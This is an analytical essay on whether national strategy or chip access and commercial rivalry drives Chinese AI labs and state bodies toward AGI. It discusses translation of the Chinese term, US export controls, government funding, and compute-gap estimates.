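# Whether compute access or national strategy drives China's pursuit of AGI

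## The question, the terms and the organisations involved

Several Chinese companies and state-backed institutes say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. Observers disagree about why. Some think the Chinese state is driving the effort. Others point to American restrictions on advanced chips and the pressure to keep up with American rivals. Still others credit the private ambition of a few founders, and think the government would mostly prefer useful software for factories and hospitals.

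Several Chinese AI companies are open about wanting to build AGI. DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI in Beijing, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, collected his remark in early 2025 along with similar ones from the heads of Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba. Government programmes put more emphasis on applying AI. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The state broadcaster's headline, which AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes in translation, included the words "application-oriented". In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a policy named AI Plus, which is meant to bring AI into nearly every industry and much of public life by 2035.

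China is short of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China had 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity, so the shares are rough, but the gap is so wide that this matters little. By November 2026, buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese-made chips, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Yet Chinese models had for some time trailed American ones by only about six months, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Any explanation of what drives China's pursuit of AGI has to account for both the chip shortage and the small gap between Chinese and American models.

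### Terms

AGI has no agreed threshold. The definition above is close to the one in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defines the threshold as more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. He gives a commercial reason for reaching it, arguing that wages make up half of world output, so a machine that could do most paid work would create the largest industry on earth. ChinaTalk reserves the slang "AGI-pilled" for people who think such systems are likely within years and invest accordingly, and a lab can name AGI as its goal without meeting that description. A government can also spend heavily on AI without aiming for AGI.

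Compute is the processing power that developers need to train, test and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips. The American company Nvidia had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for these chips in 2025, an analyst told The Straits Times. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, Pilz and colleagues report. The largest system they found, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, held 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion.

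Export controls are the US rules, in force since October 2022, that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chinese companies have partly got around them through remote access, which means renting computing power from data centres abroad. Estimates of the share of their AI computing power that came this way in late 2026 range from nearly 25 to about 30 per cent.

Diffusion is the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy, as opposed to the building of more capable models. The two need very different amounts of hardware. An education-technology founder said in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few companies that make AI applications train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the best chips. A chip shortage severe enough to cripple an AGI lab may therefore have little effect on a diffusion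 programme.

### One Chinese term, two translations

The term in Chinese official documents is 通用人工智能, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary expression for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or general-purpose. Translators use either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which have very different meanings in English. A chatbot that can draft a letter and check an invoice is general-purpose AI, but few people would call it AGI for that reason.

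Hannas, Chang and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents for *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022) and concluded that the Chinese term covers a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They accept AGI as a recognised translation but prefer "general AI", partly because the Chinese word order attaches "general" to "artificial intelligence", not to "intelligence" alone. CSET's translators later made a similar choice, "general purpose AI", in their English version of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with the head of a Beijing AI institute. They explain in a note that Chinese writers usually mean something broadly capable, not something that resembles human cognition.

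That rule of thumb is probably right about most writers, but it doesn't fit Zhu Songchun (Song-Chun Zhu in Western order), whose interview the translators were working on. Zhu describes a demanding form of AGI there. He says general AI must handle unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values. He also wants it to match the range of what humans can express, and proposes a test modelled on those for infant development.

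Official usage is less clear. In April 2023 a summary of a Politburo meeting used the term for the first time, calling for attention to its development and to the risks. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three possible English translations and quotes a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily*, which describes a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability" but does not mention human-level ability. A couple of months after the meeting, ChinaTalk notes, an article in the Party newspaper, *People's Daily*, explained the term by contrasting it with specialised AI, which suggests the more modest meaning.

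The choice of translation can change how Chinese policy is read. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an essay from the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, translates the term as AGI and finds it central to national policy. Part of its evidence is the National General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition, held in Anhui province in December 2023, which drew more than 300 project teams. A reader who takes the term to mean AGI sees a province joining a race to build human-level machines, while a reader who takes it to mean "general-purpose AI" sees a contest for useful applications, as the rest of the name suggests. The five-year plan that began in 2026 also contains the term, and a forum post headed *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* soon drew the objection that "general-purpose" was the better translation.

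The founders' statements are less ambiguous. When Wu declared in 2025 that AGI was a certainty, he used the Latin letters "AGI" in the Chinese sentence and went on to name artificial superintelligence as the final goal. He may not have been sincere, but there is little doubt about what he meant. Most of the ambiguity is in the government's statements, where each passage has to be interpreted separately.

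### The organisations

Four young companies matter most here. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese corporate records, gives their origins:

- DeepSeek dates from 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang already owned.
- Moonshot AI, also from 2023, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, its founder, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at Carnegie Mellon in the United States.
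- Z.ai, still widely known by its Chinese name, Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department in 2019. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.
- MiniMax, which Yan Junjie co-founded in Shanghai in 2021, listed there a day later.

Three much larger companies also build advanced models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models and designs some of its own chips. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, makes Hunyuan. ByteDance owns TikTok. These companies have other income, whereas the young labs make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money. Tencent has invested in all four of the young labs while competing with them.

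The state-backed institutes are smaller and less well known abroad. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a research laboratory that the US government put on its Entity List in March 2025. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled American technology to organisations on the list. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 under Zhu Songchun, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The city government and two national ministries back it, and its task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a person.

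### Who sets policy

The Politburo has 24 members, drawn from the Party, the state and the army. It signals priorities through summaries of its meetings and study sessions, which it holds nearly every month. Xi Jinping, the Party leader, chooses the subject of each study session. The State Council turns priorities into national programmes. Ministries, above all the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Science and Technology, add funding rounds, targets and standards. Local governments offer subsidies, data and access to computers.

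Within weeks of the April 2023 Politburo meeting, and seven months after the first American export controls, the city of Beijing published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The measures included a plan to pool and subsidise computing power with Alibaba's cloud business, and city officials described the need for compute as "urgent".

Among Chinese policy documents, five-year plans carry the most weight because they shape industrial priorities, public investment and what local officials carry out (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). A leader's phrase can travel down the hierarchy for months before it appears in a five-year plan, as Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* shows with Xi's slogan about "new quality productive forces". State Council documents that cover a single field rank next. For AI,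 the main ones are the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), which set the aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the AI Plus policy of 2025. Ministry notices and city measures bind fewer people but give more detail about funding. Newspaper articles and speeches by scientists are useful mainly for interpreting the higher-ranking documents.

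### American chip controls, 2022 to 2025

The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), traces how the controls tightened and then partly loosened.

| Date | US action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Nvidia can no longer freely sell its A100 and H100 chips; it designs the A800 and H800 for China |
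| October 2023 | Adds limits on a chip's total performance and performance density | The A800 and H800 fall under control; Nvidia offers the weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more tools; adds 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List | Chinese companies find it harder to make AI chips of their own |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covers cloud services | The new Trump administration rescinds it in May, so remote access stays open |
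| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia writes off billions of dollars in stock |
| August 2025 | Approves the H20 and a similar AMD chip in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Chinese authorities raise security concerns and urge companies to avoid the H20 |

*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the logic of the first three years of US export controls. The US government blocked the chips, then the machines and software for making chips, and then the components for making the machines. But Nvidia could still sell chips that fell below each threshold, so for the A800 and H800 it cut the speed at which chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The lower speed is a real handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but DeepSeek still built V3 and R1, the models that made its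 name, on H800s.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department followed with a rule allowing case-by-case approval, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The supply of American chips has therefore both tightened and eased, which makes it possible to check some claims about what access to chips explains.

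### Four questions inside one

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. It judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy, but also criticised the question of whether China is racing to AGI for treating founders, ministries and investors as a single actor. Asking what "drives" the pursuit can lead to the same mistake, because the word covers four things: why the labs aim at AGI, what limits the scale and pace of their work, what shapes their technical route, and who can redirect or stop them. Access to chips, for example, might fully explain the pace of the work without explaining why the labs aim at AGI.

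Timing and money are the best evidence of why the labs pursue AGI. If the state set the goal, the labs' talk of AGI should follow official signals, and public resources should be concentrated in a few chosen organisations. ChinaTalk said that such centralisation, together with a change of tone in public statements, would change its verdict. If the founders set the goal, they should have held it before the official signals and kept it even when officials showed no interest. If rivalry with American labs drives the pursuit, the Chinese labs' goals and deadlines should shift when an American company releases something new.

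If compute sets the pace, output should rise and fall with the supply of chips, and the labs that own the fewest should suffer first. The Skeptic argued instead that no investor believed in AGI enough to gather China's chips into large clusters. On one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they ended up scattered across small and often idle sites. On The Skeptic's view, extra chips would change little until somebody was willing to fund a large cluster.

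Dates help show whether a chip shortage explains the choice of technical route. Work on training models with less compute, or on robots and brain-inspired systems, looks like a response to scarcity if it began or grew after the US export controls of October 2022 and would fade once chips were plentiful. BIGAI opened two years before the controls, so they cannot explain its founding, though they may explain some of its later appeal.

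The state's power to redirect the labs' work is visible only when the two want different things. The clearest case is an offer of good foreign chips, which the labs want but which compete with chips from Huawei and other domestic makers. A government whose first priority was reaching AGI quickly would accept the chips and pass them to its best labs. One whose first priority was ending dependence on foreign technology would refuse many of them, even if that held the labs back. It could still have a strategy for reaching AGI, but a slower one. A government that cared mainly about applications might also refuse the chips, since the loss would mostly affect frontier training. Refusal would therefore be evidence against a sprint to AGI, but it wouldn't show whether Beijing was pursuing AGI more slowly or was mainly interested in applications. Whether Beijing made up the labs' loss with domestic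 chips would help distinguish the two. It has faced that choice since the H200 went on offer in 2026.

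## The view that state strategy drives the pursuit

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation made the fullest case for this view in October 2025, a few weeks after the State Council issued its AI Plus policy. He argues that the Party pursues frontier research and diffusion together and expects each to support the other. In his account, diffusion brings growth and revenue, which help to justify Party rule, while frontier research gives China powerful general models of its own and keeps open the route to AGI. Many commentators had concluded from AI Plus that Beijing wanted applied AI and cared little about AGI, but Johnson thinks they missed half of the strategy. If he is right, the policy's focus on uses such as factories and hospitals is not evidence against an interest in AGI, because a government with both aims would also issue such a policy.

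### Johnson's evidence, step by step

Johnson starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which listed mathematical models and theory for *tongyong rengong zhineng* among its research topics. At a Politburo study session on AI in October 2018, Xi Jinping called the technology a strategic lever in international competition and urged scientists to attempt disruptive breakthroughs. Xi did not use the plan's term, but Johnson infers an AGI ambition from the breadth of what he asked for, which ranged from basic theory to national control of key technologies.

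Local governments also promote AGI. Johnson cites the city of Beijing's support for BIGAI and regards the city's 2023 measures as the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. The measures covered subsidised computing, open training data, tests for AGI, and work on embodied and brain-inspired systems. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia, a hub for data centres, held a "general AI" contest for more than 120 enterprises. Days later Anhui held its own contest and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up their projects in the province.

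National bodies then took up the theme. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main state research organisation, opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a programme that divided the field into five branches, and Xi told the Politburo to seize the lead in AI. In June the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology discussed how to build general models into manufacturing, and in August AI Plus set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that by then AGI had become part of ordinary industrial planning.

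The state's early steps are more convincing evidence for this view than its later ones, because they show that officials were interested in AGI before ChatGPT. BIGAI opened in 2020, when Z.ai was the only one of the four young labs that existed.

The later steps of the argument depend heavily on translation. The ministry's June meeting called for general models alongside industry-specific ones, but "general model" here means a product like Alibaba's Qwen, which already exists. Johnson describes the contents of AI Plus as "AGI-adjacent" and "applied AGI", phrases broad enough to include an office assistant. Johnson also draws on evidence from businesses, treating the declaration by Alibaba's Eddie Wu that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state believes. When the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua professor for an AGI venture, Johnson saw private capital moving to match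 Party priorities. But Wu and Shanda may have been acting on their own judgement.

The timing is also a problem for this view. Nearly seven years separate Xi's two big interventions on AI, and the second came a few months after DeepSeek released R1. Johnson thinks R1 persuaded the leadership that AGI was attainable. If that is right, the Politburo was following a private lab in this case.

### The Wire China's argument

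In September 2026 The Wire China, a business magazine about China, published a similar argument with newer evidence. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The Wire China article described these releases as another "shock" for people who believed that Chinese labs weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed the mistake on analysts who had seen Beijing's emphasis on deployment and decided that China was "not AGI-pilled".

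This is a fair correction, and K3 and GLM-5.2 are hard to dismiss. But they are good evidence of the labs' aims and rather weak evidence of Beijing's, because private companies built them and had pressing reasons of their own. Fortune (2026) reported that Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100 per cent by mid-July, then lost 40 per cent in two days after Moonshot launched K3. Swings like that would push a lab towards the frontier whatever the government wanted.

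Analysts who independently reached a similar reading of policy offer better support for Johnson. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), published by the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, also describes a "dual-track approach" that joins frontier models to diffusion. Eight government departments followed the same pattern in January 2026, when they called for both a secure supply of core AI technology by 2027 and deeper use of AI in manufacturing, as Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported. These sources provide good support for the claim that Beijing wants both advanced models and wide use of AI, but they don't establish that it wants AGI in particular.

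### The ideology behind the policy

Policy is what officials fund, order and forbid. Ideology helps explain why China's leaders want technological power, and it is older and vaguer than any AI programme. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sets out the main ideas of this ideology.

The broadest goal is national rejuvenation, the Party's promise to restore China's strength and standing. DiPippo and colleagues argue that every generation of Chinese leaders since the late Qing dynasty has tried to match and then overtake the leading industrial powers. Xi has also called competition between political systems "the most essential rivalry between countries". On that view, a Chinese lead in an advanced technology is also an argument for one-party rule.

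China's policy of self-reliance is partly a belief and partly a reaction to events. It began in the Mao era as an effort to build industry with little outside help, and now concentrates on technologies that a foreign government could cut off. It became far more urgent in 2018, when the United States banned sales of components to the telecoms company ZTE, and again when American restrictions severely limited Huawei's expansion abroad.

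The doctrine of "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力, *xinzhi shengchanli*) is the most recent of these ideas. In Marxist theory, the productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to make things, and changes in them eventually transform the society. Xi's version holds that China's growth should now come from advanced technology, high-end manufacturing and digital methods, because property, infrastructure and cheap labour can no longer supply it. AI fits the doctrine well, and AGI would fit it even better, since a machine that could do most work would be the largest change in the productive forces since industrialisation. But the doctrine also justifies spending on chips, clean energy and factory equipment. The five-year plan that began in 2026 names ten new industries for special support, including embodied AI, green hydrogen and medical devices. AGI is not one of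 the ten, though the Chinese term for it appears elsewhere in the plan.

DiPippo and colleagues also tried to measure which policy goals had become more prominent. They searched Chinese academic journals for official phrases associated with 13 goals and ranked the goals by how much use of those phrases grew between 2015 and 2025. Self-reliance came first and technological leadership second. National prestige, the category that includes rejuvenation, came eleventh, and jobs and wages came last. The low rank for prestige may mean nothing, because slogans that were already widespread in 2015 had little room to grow. The top ranks are more informative, and suggest that worry about dependence on foreigners has shaped recent thinking more than concern for jobs or exports has, at least among academics who write with official priorities in mind.

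### How the new nationwide system is supposed to work

The state connects these aims to research through the new nationwide system (新型举国体制, *xinxing juguo tizhi*), which Johnson translates as "new national system". Under this system, the state builds computing centres, pays for research programmes and competitions, and sets standards for testing and safety. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance then turn the results into widely used products.

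DiPippo and colleagues describe a system in which the Party leadership sets priorities and ministries translate them into plans and tasks. In 2018 the leadership turned several informal coordinating groups into permanent commissions with their own staff, and in 2023 it added a Central Science and Technology Commission. One method ministries use, "challenge-based leadership", works like a public contest. A ministry publishes a list of technical problems, and qualified teams choose one and agree to deadlines before they receive flexible funding. State banks and investment funds supply capital, and local governments carry out much of the work.

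The new nationwide system also divides the work between state and private firms. State-owned companies keep the heavy, capital-intensive and security-sensitive industries. Beijing leaves fast-moving fields, including AI, electric vehicles and drones, largely to private firms, which it steers with incentives, official titles and political oversight. A private lab at the frontier is therefore compatible with the system.

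Local government is the weakest part of the state's strategy. Officials still win promotion mainly through visible economic growth in their own area, so they tend to back the same fashionable industries as their neighbours. In July 2025, Xi complained that officials kept proposing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

### The instruments and the money

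RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the policy tools Beijing applies to AI, from chips to applications. The National Integrated Computing Network is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. A related plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", aims to send heavy computing work to western provinces with cheaper power. Local governments give companies compute vouchers, which lower the cost of renting computing power. They also run AI pilot zones and fund state laboratories such as Shanghai AI Lab and Zhejiang Lab, which do research and train specialists.

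Most of the large sums pass through investment funds and banks. In a government guidance fund, officials put in the first capital and choose the priorities, while professional managers pick the companies and bring in other investors. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 a decade later. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (ChinaTalk, August 2026) that they became much more important as foreign and private investors withdrew. State-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of new money for Chinese venture funds in 2024. Zhang (2025) reported that the dedicated AI fund, created in January 2025, has a 13-year life and instructions to "invest early, invest small".

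| Programme | Sum | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies along the whole AI supply chain |
| "Big Fund" for semiconductors | 139 billion yuan in 2014, about 200 billion in 2019, 344 billion in 2024 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | Chips, quantum technology, drugs, AI and other priority fields |
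| Bank of China AI programme | More than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years | Loans and other finance for the AI supply chain |
| All government guidance funds | More than 13 trillion yuan promised by 2025, about half of it invested | Every priority industry |

These sums overlap, so they can't be added together. The total also depends on the counting method. Wang counts each fund's registered capital and gives 7.7 trillion yuan in commitments up to the end of 2024.

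The Bank of China's trillion-yuan AI pledge is a state-owned bank's promise of finance, much of which borrowers will have to repay, rather than a national AGI budget. The bank offers a loan for computing power in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to Bank of China's *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*. The pledge averages about 200 billion yuan a year. Xinhua's *Bank of China Boosts Tech Finance to Empower Innovation* reported that the bank's lending to technology companies already stood at 4.38 trillion yuan in March 2025, having grown by 325 billion in three months. In May 2026 the bank also promised at least a trillion yuan to biomedicine, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026).

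A better guide to actual investment comes from Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), who estimate in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that state-guided funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They combined two databases of Chinese investment deals with the national register of companies. Government funds mostly invest in other funds, so they followed the money through up to four layers until it reached a firm that made something. They counted a firm as an AI firm if its registered description contained any of a list of keywords, from "deep learning" to "big data", "robotics" and "automation".

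About 1.4 million firms met that test, and 9,623 of them received government venture money. A summary of the study, Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, gives the impression that the money reached all 1.4 million. Dividing the $184 billion among the 9,623 firms gives an average of roughly $19 million each over the whole period, a tiny fraction of the cost of xAI's largest computer. The data stop in 2023, the year DeepSeek and Moonshot began, so the $184 billion figure provides very little evidence about how those two labs got started.

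### Objections and replies

These totals cover almost anything described as AI, which makes them questionable evidence of an AGI strategy. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds put 23 per cent of their investment into AI, only slightly more than the 21 per cent that private funds did. RAND reports that Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, which suggests that officials expect most of the benefits to come from outside the AI industry itself.

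Johnson reasonably replies that chips, data centres and trained engineers serve a frontier lab as well as a factory, so a government that believed in both AGI and applications would pay for the whole supply chain. Broad spending is therefore consistent with a pursuit of AGI, but it isn't evidence of one, because a government interested only in applications would buy most of the same things.

Critics also say the money is spread thinly. Many local funds have to invest within their own province, so weak local companies get capital that stronger ones elsewhere could have used. According to Wang, China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, many nearly identical. Investors proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, and many of the finished centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Supposedly patient capital is also often short-term. More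 than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's stake if it misses a target, and local officials usually change posts within five years.

Wang replies that this kind of waste has built Chinese industries before. Some 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, and about 400 closed once subsidies began to shrink, but the survivors could undercut foreign rivals. The rush into language models similarly cut the price of using them by more than 90 per cent. The scattered investments may also be systematic. Beraja and colleagues found that when a firm received both state and private venture money, the state money came first in 71 per cent of cases, which suggests that officials' choices guide private investors.

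These are good replies if the aim is a large and cheap AI industry. They are less persuasive for AGI, because training a frontier model requires a great deal of computing power in one place, and a hundred competing local projects disperse it. Before investment, the firms that government funds chose had also produced about a third as much software as those private investors chose. They grew faster afterwards, but from a lower base, and did not catch up in total output. This looks more like regional development than a programme to build AGI.

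Another criticism concerns Johnson's claim that policy has been steady since 2017. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Beijing has swung between control and growth as its view of China's economy and technological position has changed. The regulatory campaign of 2021, which included a record fine of 18.2 billion yuan for Alibaba, is hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because Beijing would have needed those companies for it. Johnson, who predicts that officials will set targets for models and computing while insisting that frontier work stays "safe, reliable, and controllable", could answer that control is part of the strategy. The same answer helps with an objection drawn from Chinese diplomacy. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, notes that China's vision of AI governance resists an AGI that trains itself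 and escapes human control, but a Party that wanted AGI on its own terms would also resist such a system.

The strongest objection to this view comes from RAND's own account of industrial policy, *Full Stack*, which credits private technology firms' innovation with most of China's recent progress in AI and says state support made an already strong sector more competitive. It also says that discussion in Beijing centres on industrial uses, while Washington sometimes talks of a race to AGI. Supporters of the state-strategy view can reply that the new nationwide system is designed to produce private success, and the division of labour that DiPippo and colleagues describe supports them. But if private success counts as evidence of state direction, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the view. DeepSeek is also difficult for the view to explain, because Liang Wenfeng funded it with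 hedge-fund money when the state was supplying most of the new capital for Chinese venture funds.

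## The view that chips and competition drive it

DeepSeek is easier to explain if Chinese labs want what American labs want and differ mainly in how much compute they can get. On this view, Chinese AI looks smaller, cheaper and more practical than American AI because its developers are short of chips. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate said, "If they had the chips, they'd build the clusters." Competition explains the hurry, because a lab that falls behind its rivals in San Francisco or Beijing loses users, staff and investors, whatever its government thinks about AGI.

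China's data-centre boom supports this view. The country has plenty of most things an AI lab needs, but it can neither buy nor make enough advanced chips for the new centres. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Financial Times reporting, describes Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centres running or planned. Electricity there costs less than half the Beijing price. Builders finish a new centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States.

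### How a shortage of compute limits a lab

An AI lab uses its chips to serve users, train its next model, and run experiments to decide what that model should be. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development in 2025. The group had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) adds evidence from the stock-market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai. Before training the model it will release, a lab tests ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases.

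Experiments are also the easiest job to cut. Users leave if the service is slow, and a smaller final training run usually means a worse model, but a lab can postpone an experiment without outsiders noticing. The damage appears later, when the lab has fewer new ideas for its next model.

Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described this problem at a conference at Tsinghua University in January 2026. He said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and that OpenAI and others were putting large amounts of it into next-generation research, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to meet daily demand from users. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports the remarks, citing the South China Morning Post.

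Other estimates fall near the bottom of Lin's range, though that range is very wide and engineers always want more chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to one, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report from ServerNews. Epoch AI found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

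The shortage sometimes affects paying customers as well. Moonshot reportedly stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it couldn't keep up with demand for Kimi K3, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *The Nvidia Scandal Could Help America Win the AI Race*. The shortage also makes hiring harder. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese labs struggle to attract researchers from the United States partly because they offer less freedom to try new ideas, though they also pay only about an eighth as much.

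Compute also affects the pace of releases. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought chips were only part of the problem. He said at the Tsinghua conference that Chinese labs were expert at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked the "risk-taking spirit" to define the next paradigm. A lab with no spare compute can run few experiments that might fail, so scarcity may have caused some of this caution. But Yao also wanted companies to move resources from deployment to basic research, which they could do with the chips they have.

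### How large the gap is

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that compute should be the main measure of the rivalry between the United States and China. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The Chinese total included 1.9 million chips that Nvidia was expected to sell there in 2024 and 2025, some of which probably never arrived, given the licence requirement of April 2025. But CSIS left out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad.

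Counting chips overstates China's computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, plus more electricity and more complicated engineering. Between 2022 and June 2026, China received 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but less than 10 per cent of their computing power, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

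Chinese sources give higher shares. In September 2026 the engineer Wu Hequan told a conference that China had 21 per cent of global computing capacity, as reported by Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. The main estimates measure different things:

| What the estimate measures | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 15% | 75% | Pilz and colleagues |
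| AI computing power that companies own, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Not comparable | Epoch AI |
| AI computing power supplied from 2022 to June 2026 | Just under 10% | 72% | Banyan Hill |
| Computing capacity in general, September 2026 | 21% | 46% | Li |
| Data-centre capacity, 2026 | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | Világgazdaság |

The figures for data centres and general computing capacity are weak evidence about AGI, since ordinary servers add to both. The ownership figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. Adding them would raise the ownership share to between 7 and 8 per cent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because much of the country's computing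 infrastructure is hard to observe. A share of about 10 per cent, give or take a few points, seems reasonable.

The smuggling estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in total at the end of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. Both numbers are uncertain, but OpenAI seems to have had nearly as much AI compute as all of China. The American share of newly supplied compute has risen. It was a little over 60 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

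### Spending, and whether money or chips is scarcer

In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI hardware over three years, more than its total capital spending over the previous decade. That is about $17.5 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026 alone, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, from the Washington think tank Brookings. On average, each of the four plans to spend about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

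Newer figures allow a fairer comparison. Goldman Sachs projected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion in 2026, against $764 billion for five American companies, the same four plus Oracle. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), which reports the projection, also gives growth rates of over 80 per cent for the Chinese companies and about 76 per cent for the American ones. At those rates, the American companies' lead of more than seven to one would hardly change from year to year.

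Chinese labs are short of compute because export controls restrict their access to chips and because they have limited capital, according to Brookings. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

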